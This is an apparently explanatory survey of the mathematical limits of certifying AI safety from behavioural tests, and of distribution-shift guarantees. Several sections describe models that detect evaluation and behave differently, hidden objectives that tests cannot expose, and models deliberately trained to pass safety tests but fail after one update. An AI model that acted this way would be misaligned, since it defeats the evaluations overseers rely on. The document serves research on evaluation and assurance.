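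### What the assumptions contribute

A rational robot has one reward function for all states, so its answer in one state limits what it can do in others. With known features, k well-chosen answers can determine that function. Rationality alone would not rule out any policy because, as Brown and colleagues point out, every policy is rational under a reward of zero. The robot's answers must also reflect its real reward, since a robot whose reward depended on passing the test would have a reason to give the expected answers.

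Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption. They defend it by arguing that a neural network can learn complex features, that a robot can detect when a person's input doesn't fit its features, and that an approximate reward can still produce a useful test.

Sampled actions can't establish exact alignment without assumptions about the policy. Suppose that in some state a robot chooses between the right action and a fatal one with equal probability. It will choose the right one 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts, and no finite number of samples reduces the chance of passing to zero. Brown and colleagues compared three rules of thumb for choosing which states to test when testers can only ask for actions. In random gridworlds, tests based on weights or preferences classified every robot correctly. The best rule of thumb, asking about the routes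 that would teach a learner most, was nearly as accurate. Another, asking about every state where the best action is much better than the average one, required many more questions and careful tuning.

In a driving simulation, the tester had no written reward and had to infer one from preferences between pairs of drives. When a simulated person supplied the preferences, the best tests made no errors, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test classified 72 per cent of robots correctly, which is encouraging for a first attempt but too inaccurate for a certificate.

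### A policy that copies a safe one

In *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026), Liu considers a tester who sees only behaviour and can't assume that the system is rational. A history is everything that has happened in an interaction so far, and some histories can arise in use but not in the test. For any safe policy, one can construct an unsafe policy that copies it on every history the test can reach but fails on a set B of histories the test can't reach.

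The two policies behave identically throughout the test. At the first step they face the same histories and choose each action with the same probability, so they also face the same histories at the second step, and so on. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both policies, and so does any verdict based on the transcripts. A tester who certifies the safe policy 95 per cent of the time will certify the unsafe one just as often. If histories in B make up 5 per cent of use, the unsafe policy fails in at least 5 per cent of cases.

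This argument assumes that use includes histories the test cannot reach, and that the unsafe copy is among the policies the system might have. The first premise is often true. An English-language test, for example, never reaches a conversation in Hindi. Brown and colleagues rule out the second by assuming that the weights that determine a rational robot's answers in the test also determine its behaviour elsewhere. The two results are therefore compatible.

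### Failures that tests seldom reach

If the histories in B are rare in testing but not impossible, enough tests will find them. Suppose that each test independently enters B with probability p and that the system always fails there. The probability that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/10,000, a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once requires 0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, and so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

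If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tests on average, a tester needs about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 46,000 for a 99 per cent chance. Ten thousand tests give a 63 per cent chance, even though they contain one failure on average. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) approximates the number of tests needed as ln(1/η) / p, where p is the chance that a single test shows the failure and η is the accepted chance of missing it in every test. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tests, this gives 2,996 tests at 95 per cent.

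The same formula can be used to work out what a tester can conclude from zero failures in n tests. If the true failure rate were above about 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can reject such rates with 95 per cent confidence. After 30,000 clean tests, the tester can reject rates above 1 in 10,000, but a system with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would still have a 22 per cent chance of passing all 30,000. With exactly one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 tests to reject rates above 1 in 10,000. If the developers then retrain the system to fix the fault, the earlier results apply only to the version before retraining.

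These limits apply to the test distribution. If each state's density in use is at most C times its density in testing, the limit for use is C times as high.

| Tests without a failure | Limit on the failure rate in tests | Limit in use, C = 2 | Limit in use, C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | None |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.020% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00060% | 0.15% |

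The tests also have to be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of 300 prompts provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate prompts. And if the grader misses half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many tests.

Srivastava calculates how wrong an estimate of risk in use must be when a failure is rarer in testing than in use. One model is safe, and the other fails completely on inputs that have probability ε in testing and at least δ in use. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk from n random tests, its average error for at least one of these models is at least

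(δ/4) · (1 − ε)^n.

In the road hazard example, ε was 1/10,000 and δ was 1/20. With these values, the error is at least 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 tests and at least 0.06 points after 30,000.

Srivastava proves that choosing each test in light of earlier answers doesn't help if the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, because every new test then has the same small chance of hitting one. But random scattering makes these inputs as rare in use as in testing. With ε at 1/10,000, the guaranteed error is at most 0.0025 percentage points.

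Srivastava needs a cryptographic construction to make failures common in use yet hidden from a tester who chooses tests cleverly. Someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key needed to produce the dangerous inputs, and the tester doesn't have it. This models sabotage but doesn't fit Srivastava's own example of a self-driving car that rarely met snow in testing, since a tester can think to test in snow.

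### Hypotheses that tests cannot separate

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to what a system is really trying to do. In this work, an alignment hypothesis is a complete account of how the system would behave in every possible history, for example because of a particular goal. The theorem has three premises:

1. The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
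2. Some of the hypotheses let behaviour depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on all the tested histories and disagree on others.

No test restricted to those histories can therefore determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The proof is the same as for the copying policy, because both hypotheses give every transcript the same probability. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third premise, as two hypotheses that agree on everything the tester observes are indistinguishable by definition. The proof doesn't need the second premise, but that premise gives a reason to expect such pairs in practice, since some models recognise tests fairly well. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

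In a simulated gridworld, blue guardrails surround a bridge across lava in all 1,000 test layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it only when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed in 0.009 per cent of runs and the second in 0.008 per cent. When Santos-Grueiro removed the guardrails from half the layouts, the failure rates were 0.024 per cent and 48.4 per cent, respectively.

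Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open language model to respond in one harmless way when its instructions signalled a test and in another when they signalled real use. The model did this perfectly on new prompts but became unreliable when the signals were reworded. This shows that a model can have such a policy, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

The paper also gives an upper bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations together carry about whether it is being tested. If tests and real use are equally common, the total variation distance between the system's actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). When I is 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1. If the system can always tell the two settings apart, I is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it doesn't restrict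 behaviour at all.

This gives developers a reason to make tests realistic, but a certificate is hard to obtain this way. Because Z includes the task itself, an unusual request can reveal a test as surely as an odd file name can. To keep the distance below 1 in 10,000, I must be about 0.000000005 or less, and it would be hard to establish that the leak is that small.

### Sound, complete and tractable

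The proofs so far concern testers who see only behaviour. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues more broadly that no procedure for classifying AI systems as aligned or unaligned can be sound, complete and tractable, and offers two proofs. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system. A complete one certifies every aligned system, with alignment judged over all possible inputs. A tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

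The first proof shows that checking whether a simple rule holds for every input in a region is NP-complete for an ordinary feedforward network, so no fast method can be right about every network unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, no method is always right, however slow. Agarwal notes that this second result doesn't apply to language models with a fixed context length and finite precision. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and exact solvers can handle some moderately large networks.

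The second proof uses a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If no test falls in that gap, a procedure that judges systems by these tests must give both the same verdict. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, so it must reject the aligned one too.

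This proof has two weaknesses as a claim about all certificates. First, the two systems must receive the same verdict only if the procedure sees nothing but their outputs. Agarwal's definition gives the procedure the system itself, and a procedure that could read θ would immediately give the right verdict. Second, testers normally know the standard before they choose their tests, and a single test at 0.05 would distinguish these two systems. Agarwal's lower bound on the share of aligned systems that a procedure must miss avoids this second weakness by placing the boundary after the tester has chosen the tests. The argument is more convincing for large neural networks, where nobody knows which few inputs would show whether the system is aligned, but even there it limits only testing, not verification in general.

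Agarwal's experiment shows the difference. It uses a small trained network with two inputs, whose output should be at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bound propagation passes whole ranges of inputs through the network to calculate a lower limit on the output. It certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square and was inconclusive from 64 per cent upwards. Agarwal presents the failure on the full square as confirmation of the second proof. But the certified region contains infinitely many inputs, and the method covered them by calculating from the network's weights, without testing individual inputs. On the full square, the calculated limits may have been too loose, or the network's output may have fallen below 0.5 somewhere, since the network was right at only 95 per cent of the points checked in training.

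A method can have any two of the three properties. Exact solvers are sound and complete for simple rules on bounded networks, but can be extremely slow. Interval methods are sound and fast, but only for a limited region. Ordinary test scores are fast and apply to any system, but a misaligned system can still pass. Agarwal recommends specifying, for every safety claim, which property it gives up and what it does and doesn't cover.

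*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a certificate for systems of several AI agents as a lower limit on reliability, the assumptions behind that limit, and a scope. The scope specifies the mix of tasks, the model versions and how the agents are connected. The certificate lapses if any of these changes.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary policies

Critics can reply that these are worst cases over all possible policies, while training produces only some of them. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce a policy that copies a safe one in exactly the tested situations. The proofs don't rule out this reply. Liu's argument assumes a class of policies that can vary freely outside the test, and Santos-Grueiro makes an exception for constraints that fix behaviour there. Srivastava leaves open whether clever testing does better against narrower classes of model.

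Experiments with trained networks partly support the reply. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position near the right end during training was enough for agents to learn to collect coins everywhere, though their training score didn't require it. But agents that had always found the coin at the far right ran past it when it was moved, though nobody had designed them to do so. Networks generalize in regular ways, but not always as their developers intended. The reply is also weaker when developers retrain a system until it passes, because this selects specifically for good behaviour on the tested histories.

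The Effective Altruism Forum post *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals* accepts that its examples of deceptive test results are unrealistic and that tests are useful, but it asks readers who feel sure that current models are different what justifies their confidence. They might cite the training method, the architecture or experience with similar models. None of these is a test result for the model in question, so each is a bridge assumption and needs its own evidence. Liu names three general kinds of bridge: tests that reach more of the histories in use, restrictions on the policies the system could have, and trustworthy evidence other than behaviour.

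### Wider coverage

The simplest way to widen a test's coverage is to add the missing situations. In Santos-Grueiro's gridworld, a single layout without guardrails would expose the second agent about 97 per cent of the time, but the tester would first have to suspect that guardrails mattered.

Another way is to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each query, which is more informative than checking whether one reply was harmful. With 1,000 queries, they measure how the highest probabilities grow between the top 1 per cent of queries and the top 0.1 per cent. They then extend the trend to the top 0.001 per cent, which a deployment of 100,000 queries would reach. Their forecasts were accurate for several kinds of behaviour, including dangerous chemical advice and attempts to gain power, though they warn that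 the results can depend on the particular test set. The method relies on the trend continuing. If a model had a separate fault that only one query in a million set off, the trend among ordinary queries would probably not reveal it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The data were 309 harmful requests, each worded 25 ways. A random 30 per cent of these 7,725 queries was enough to forecast reliably how likely the rest were to include a query above a given level of risk. The random split probably put versions of most requests in both parts, so the result is good evidence about new wordings but weaker evidence about new kinds of request.

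### Restricted policies

Brown and colleagues provide the clearest example of a restriction that makes a short test sufficient, but they got their perfect results with robots that were built to be rational. Developers could instead train a system so that the necessary assumption holds. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes this for forecasts of a model's worst failures. During training, the method repeatedly splits a set of tasks at random into a small group and a large group that represents deployment. It uses the risk scores in the small group to forecast the worst score in the large one, and fine-tunes the model to make these forecasts accurate.

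A model with predictable failures isn't necessarily safe, but its developers would be better able to decide whether to release it. However, the restriction is itself a product of training. Both groups come from the same set of tasks, so accurate forecasts for one mix of tasks are not evidence that forecasts would be accurate for another.

### Evidence from inside the model

Some claims depend little on bridge assumptions. For example, a single success can show that a model has a dangerous ability. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept behavioural tests as evidence for such claims, and for claims that bias or errors stay within specific limits. They consider these tests insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model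 without one. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and found that rules on the most serious risks tend to presuppose evidence from inside the model, which independent evaluators usually can't obtain.

Two studies offer encouraging results. In one, linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In the other, teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Teams with interpretability tools, which help people analyse a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the data. This comparison doesn't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

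Such probes are still far from providing a certificate. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive responses but also flags about 1 per cent of honest ones. Among a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones. The probe's accuracy is also an average over its test examples, so it may not hold in new states, just as the behaviour it is meant to check may not. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify these claims by itself, and propose adding probes and similar methods to existing voluntary evaluations.

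Srivastava derives how many samples a tester would need to estimate a model's risk in deployment using an imperfect probe. If the probe's true-positive and true-negative rates add up to 1.9, an estimate within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.2 million samples. The theorem assumes that the tester already has samples from deployment, so it is little help before release. A tester who has those samples and can run the model and score its answers could average the loss instead, which by Hoeffding's inequality takes about 18,000 samples.

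Internal evidence matters most if the system will change after the test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues) proves that even unlimited tests of behaviour can't certify how a network will behave after further training. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 0.01 and 100, the output always equals the input, so no test of behaviour can tell the two versions apart. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the other. If it subtracts 0.001 times the other weight from each, the first version then multiplies its input by about 0.998 and the second by about −9.

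Bakman and colleagues rearrange the last two layers of a larger network in a similar way, so that it gives a forbidden answer after one step of training on harmless data. They also deliberately trained language models that passed standard tests of safety, privacy and honesty but failed all three after a single harmless update. Ordinary developers have no reason to build such models, but Bakman and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove a model's safeguards by accident. They conclude that certifying a model that will be updated requires evidence about its weights, the update rule or its behaviour after the update.

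## Guarantees designed for a change of distribution

A hospital that is about to start using an image classifier usually has plenty of its own scans, even if no doctor has checked the classifier's answers on them. A developer with a log of new users' prompts is in a similar position. Such unlabelled data show which inputs occur in the new setting but not which answers would be right. Several lines of research combine these data with old test results to get guarantees where the density-ratio bound C · ε gives none. Others start from a collection of requirements or environments that testers choose.

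Most of this theory concerns classifiers that give each input one of two labels. For an AI system, the input could be a state together with a proposed action, and the label could be whether the action is acceptable.

### A bound with a term nobody can observe

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then sorts a new user's. Let H be the class of classifiers that the learner can choose from, and let h be its choice. Their bound, leaving out sampling error, is

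err_new(h) ≤ err_old(h) + D + λ.

The first term, err_old(h), is the share of old inputs that h gets wrong, which testers can measure with labelled data. D is a distance between the two distributions that depends on H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones, and D is the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs. Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest total error on the two distributions. The last term, λ, is that total.

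The proof compares h with h*. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on new inputs is at most D higher than on old ones. On an old input, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_old(h) + err_old(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the errors of h* on old and new inputs sum to λ.

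D can be small even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose a classifier flags patients whose blood pressure is above a cut-off. The old clinic's gauge shows only even numbers, the new clinic's shows every whole number, and readings are spread evenly from 101 to 200 in both. Odd readings never occur in the old data, so no finite C exists. But two cut-offs disagree only on the readings between them, and the share of patients in any such range differs between the clinics by at most 0.01, so D is 0.01. If one cut-off is right for both clinics, λ is zero and the error rises by at most one percentage point.

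Testers can estimate D without labels. Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which it can't do well if D is small. However, the estimate needs a lot of data. For a linear rule with nine inputs and 100,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 0.2 at 95 per cent confidence. Computing D exactly is also impractical for most classes because, as *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024) points out, its definition involves going through every classifier in the class.

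No amount of unlabelled data can determine λ. Suppose that low readings are the dangerous ones in the new clinic, so every correct label is reversed. The readings are the same as before, and so is D, but λ is now at least 0.99 and the bound is useless. Labels from the new clinic would reveal this, but a tester with enough of them could measure err_new(h) directly and wouldn't need the bound. In practice, a small λ is a bridge assumption, namely that some classifier in H works well in both places.

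Enlarging H makes this assumption easier to satisfy but increases D. If H contained every possible rule, one of them would label the readings from both clinics correctly, as long as each reading had a single correct label. But two rules in H could then differ only on odd readings, which would raise D from 0.01 to 0.5. Large neural networks probably have the same problem, since they can represent a very wide range of rules.

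### Accepting or rejecting the new data

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) avoids computing D by allowing the learner to reject the new data. The learner receives labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones, then either rejects the new data as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness requires that if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε on the new distribution. Completeness requires the learner to accept whenever the old and new inputs have the same distribution, which prevents it from satisfying the definition by rejecting everything.

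Soundness must hold for every possible new distribution. This is achievable because the definition restricts which labels can be correct. In the simplest version, it requires that some rule in a known class label both the old and the new inputs correctly.

Linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a threshold, are an example. With two features and a threshold of zero, the boundary between the labels is a straight line through the origin. Suppose the old inputs form a round, bell-shaped cloud around the origin and the learner has found the boundary to within 1 degree. The correct label is then uncertain only in two thin wedges, which cover 4 of the 360 degrees and contain about 1.1 per cent of the old data. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in the wedges. If the share is still about 1 per cent, it accepts, and its error is at most about 1 per cent wherever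 the other new inputs lie. It would reject if the share were 40 per cent.

The guarantee would still hold even if every new input were a thousand times farther from the origin than any old one. At that distance, it depends on the assumption that the boundary stays straight. Brown and colleagues' driver's test for robots relied on a similar assumption, that known features determine the reward in every state.

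A general linear rule can have a boundary so far from the centre that nearly all the old inputs have the same label, and the learner then can't find the boundary's direction. Klivans and colleagues instead compare moments, averages of the inputs and of their products, such as squares and cubes. If enough moments of the new data match those of the old, few new inputs can lie far out in any direction, so it is safe to give them all the common label. If the moments don't match, the learner rejects the new data.

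For linear rules through the origin, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, d, and in 1/ε. For general linear rules and bell-shaped training data, it is d raised to a power that grows with log(1/ε). Matching moments also works for decision trees and combinations of linear rules, but it can be very slow. For a combination of linear rules, the power of d grows roughly with 1/ε², which is 100 when ε is 0.1. Certification makes some classes much harder to learn. An ordinary learner takes time exponential in roughly the square root of d to learn convex regions, while any testable learner needs time exponential in d.

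If no rule in the class labels both distributions perfectly, the best error guarantee is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no testable learner can avoid a dependence on λ.

Completeness is also a weak requirement, because it applies only if the distribution hasn't changed at all. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that the original method can reject a new distribution that differs from the old one by far less than ε. Their version first removes outliers from the new data, and accepts if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most a constant multiple of ε. This is an improvement, but a developer who wants an error of 1 per cent still has no guarantee of acceptance when a tenth of users' requests are new.

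Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of model. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) tests a localised form of the distance between the distributions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient methods for broad classes of regression problems, in which the output is a number. One method covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, provided the training inputs meet certain conditions. Such networks are still far simpler than a language model, which has many layers and takes text as input.

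### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole dataset is wasteful if only a few of its inputs are unfamiliar. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system trained to detect abnormal lung scans using scans made before 2019, which included no cases of COVID-19. Doctors would want the system to set aside the puzzling scans and classify the rest.

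In their framework, PQ learning, P is the old distribution and Q the new one. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to classify. With probability at least 1 − δ, these must satisfy

P(x is outside S) + Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The limit ε on abstentions applies to the old distribution, P, because no fixed limit could hold for the new one, Q. If every new input were unlike anything in training, the learner might have to abstain on all of them. But its abstention rate under Q is at most its rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. If 30 per cent of the new scans show an unknown disease and the others look like the old ones, the learner abstains on at most 30 per cent plus ε.

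Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on the old data but often disagrees with it on the new data. The old data can't show which is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

For example, suppose a reading is acceptable if it lies within some unknown interval. The old data contain acceptable readings from 40 to 60 and unacceptable ones below 20 and above 90. The intervals 40–60 and 20–90 both fit these data, so the labels between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 90 are unknown. If many new readings fall in those gaps, Rejectron abstains there.

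This approach might have helped the Lavaland robots that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. If another classifier fitted all the training terrain but classified lava differently from theirs, the robots would have had a reason to abstain. But they would have needed unlabelled readings from the new map before they set out.

The unlabelled data are necessary because any trained classifier misclassifies some inputs, and the new distribution could consist almost entirely of those inputs. For example, a spammer who finds a single message that gets past a filter can send it a million times. To test such a case, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on lower-case handwritten letters, then repeated some of the misclassified letters many times in the test set. In another test, they mixed in capital letters. A simple variant of their algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it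 accepted, and most of those it rejected were the repeated errors or capitals.

Protection against arbitrary changes of distribution requires more data. With n examples and a class of complexity d, the error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), compared with d/n for ordinary learning. For a complexity of 10 and 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable. They also assume that the correct label for an input never changes. In their example of a detector for illegal images, this assumption fails if the law changes. They warn that abstentions can fall unfairly on groups missing from the training data, in which case collecting more varied data is better.

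Rejectron also needs to solve search problems that are intractable for many classes. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that rejecting whole datasets is no easier than abstaining on individual inputs if the method has to work for every training distribution. They convert any efficient learner of this kind into an efficient PQ learner, which abstains on individual inputs. The original learner rejects a dataset when it detects some difference between old and new inputs. Their method combines many of these weak signals until it can divide the inputs into regions, and it abstains on regions that contain almost only new inputs.

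Researchers already had strong evidence that efficient PQ learning is impossible even for linear rules unless the training distribution has special structure. The conversion extends this evidence to testable learning. Practical guarantees of either kind therefore need an assumption about the training data, such as that they follow a bell curve, and such assumptions are hard to justify for users' prompts. But the same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for linear rules that needs no such assumption if it can request the correct labels for inputs it chooses. AI developers can often get these labels by paying people to judge invented prompts.

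### Sampling whole requirements

Designers often have no data from the new setting but do have many separate expectations of the system. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed Aligned-PAC learning, which treats each expectation as one draw from a larger population. A requirement, which they call a proxy, has three parts: a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples, and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. Let T be a distribution over requirements. The objective is to find a system h that minimises

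Pr_{(ℓ, D, τ) ~ T} [ E_{x ~ D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ],

which is the probability that h violates a randomly drawn requirement.

Designers of a driving network that imitates humans can write one requirement for imitation in ordinary traffic and another for collisions in hazardous situations. Suppose hazards make up one moment in 10,000 and the network has a collision in half of them. In ordinary traffic, these collisions add only 0.00005 to its average loss. On a distribution made up entirely of hazards, its loss is 0.5, far above any sensible threshold. Once the network meets the imitation requirement, further improvement in imitation counts for nothing, so it can't make up for the collisions. Another requirement could be a full stop at stop signs, which human drivers often roll through.

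Designers can then hold back some requirements from training and use them as a test. The first validation theorem scores a system on each requirement by the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The misalignment gap is the average score over all requirements in T minus the average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, testers can use

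N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε²

fresh requirements, rounded up, with 1/ε examples of each. They also make N random draws from the training requirements, with 1/ε fresh examples each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements, ten examples per draw and 70,120 examples in total.

Because each excess over a threshold is squared, an accuracy of 0.1 is coarser than it seems. If a system met every training requirement but exceeded the threshold of every fresh one by 0.3, the gap would be only 0.09, so the estimate could still be zero. With ε at 0.01, the theorem's guarantee needs about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more efficient estimator, which uses only a few examples for most requirements, reduces the number of examples to the order of 1/ε². Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of fresh requirements must also be of this order in the worst case.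 A small gap is also not enough for a certificate, because a system that does equally badly on training and fresh requirements has no gap.

They also give a more practical test that takes less work. Testers accept the system only if it passes every requirement in a fresh sample. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each, a system whose loss exceeds more than a tenth of all thresholds by over 0.1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The test can reject good systems, since one whose true loss is exactly at the threshold may fail by chance.

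In both tests, the system has to be final before testers draw the sample. If developers retrain it after a failure, they need new requirements. Few organisations have thousands of independent requirements to spare, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them. They acknowledge that the generator might have the same blind spots as the system under test. Their theory leaves open how many training requirements a system needs before it will also satisfy unseen ones.

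### Certifying a family of environments

Testers sometimes know which environments a system might enter but not which it will enter. In the ICML paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask how many tests are needed to estimate a fixed model's expected loss to within ε in every environment on a list.

If the environments have no inputs in common, a result in one is no evidence about the others, so testing m environments takes on the order of m/ε² samples. If the environments overlap, testers can use the same samples for all of them. They choose a mixture distribution q, draw inputs from it, and use importance weighting to estimate the loss in each environment. To stop a few large weights from dominating an estimate, they split the sample into blocks and take the median of the block averages.

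The number of tests depends on the chi-squared divergence, which earlier measured how far a policy had moved from its reference. Let V be the largest divergence of any environment from q, with q chosen to make this as small as possible. The method needs on the order of

(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²

samples. Suppose that each of 1,000 user groups picks its prompts evenly from a different half of the same pool of topics. If testers sample the whole pool evenly, each prompt is at most twice as likely in any group as in the sample, and V is at most 1. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, the shared test needs about 200,000 samples, compared with about 99 million for separate tests of every group.

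The method can also cover infinitely many environments if a finite list comes close enough to all of them. For instance, each input might be a list of k yes-or-no features, and the environments might differ only in how common a "yes" is, which can take infinitely many values. The number of samples then grows roughly with the square root of k.

Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows the whole family in advance, including the probabilities needed for the weights. They leave partly known families to future work. Their guarantee also applies only to averages. They prove an impossibility result for claims that a model follows a rule on every input, similar to the results for finite tests without further structure.

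### Whether the problem has only moved up a level

A sceptic could object that these methods replace one unexplained distribution with another. What each depends on is easier to judge side by side:

| Source | What testers must sample | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | Labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones | One classifier in the class does well on both |
| Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan | Labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones | A rule in the class fits both sets of labels, and the old inputs have a known shape |
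| Goldwasser and colleagues | Labelled old inputs and unlabelled new ones | A rule in the class gives the correct labels, which don't change |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Fresh requirements and examples of each | The population of requirements represents what the designers want |
| Wu and colleagues | Inputs from a mixture they choose | The environments in use are on the list, with known probabilities |

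The objection applies most directly to Aligned-PAC. If a system may violate a share ε of requirements, it can completely fail any requirement whose probability under T is ε or less. An average over states likewise permits complete failure in a rare state. A requirement with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 30 per cent chance of appearing among 3,506 draws. A requirement that nobody thought of, such as one about lava in Alice's case, has no chance of being drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements.

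Moving up a level still has advantages. Traffic determines how often a car meets hazards, but designers decide how much weight hazards have in T. They can devote a tenth of all requirements to hazards even if hazards are much rarer on the road. Regulators and critics can also inspect the list of requirements and point out what is missing, which they can't do for a deployment distribution that nobody has observed. A requirement written for one purpose may also expose faults that nobody had in mind. However, each requirement is an average over its own distribution, so a rare failure within the hazard requirement can remain hidden.

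The expected loss in a mixture of environments is the average of the expected losses in each environment, weighted by their proportions. If testers know each of these losses to within ε, they can calculate the loss in any mixture to within ε once they know its proportions. Even without the proportions, the loss can't exceed the worst of the separate losses. A car certified separately for rain, fog and sunshine therefore needs no new test when it moves somewhere with more frequent fog, but its certificate doesn't cover snow.

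The objection largely doesn't apply to testable learning and PQ learning, since neither requires a distribution over future distributions. Their guarantees hold for any new distribution that testers can sample. But they assume a class of possible rules, and this assumption is usually stronger than most AI developers could defend. The sample also has to come from the distribution the system will face. If users' behaviour changes again a month later, the earlier acceptance no longer applies and the learner needs another sample.

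### Policies that change their own inputs

A sample of new inputs is harder to get when the system will influence them. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, describe a classifier that decides loan applications and an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings. The classifier penalises debt twice as heavily as it rewards savings, so the applicant uses all the savings to pay off half the debt. When enough applicants respond like this, the distribution of applicants changes in a way that depends on the classifier.

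Chen, Tang and colleagues prove that the bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds when the classifier itself causes the change of distribution. But the bound is less useful in this case, because nobody can collect even unlabelled data from the new distribution until the classifier is in use, so D has to be assumed, along with λ. Their setting is also simpler than an agent's, since applicants respond to a fixed classifier that doesn't act over a sequence of steps.

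Aligned-PAC can partly accommodate an agent if each example is a task and the loss depends on everything the agent does during it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the loss for reinforcement learning this way. For a requirement about hazards, each example could then start with the car in a dangerous situation and let it drive, so that any states its own mistakes cause count towards the loss. Testers could do the same for a family of environments. But the distribution of starting situations stays fixed, so this approach doesn't cover a chatbot whose answers today affect what its users ask next month. The work on testable learning described above concerns classification and regression, where a prediction has no effect on the next input.

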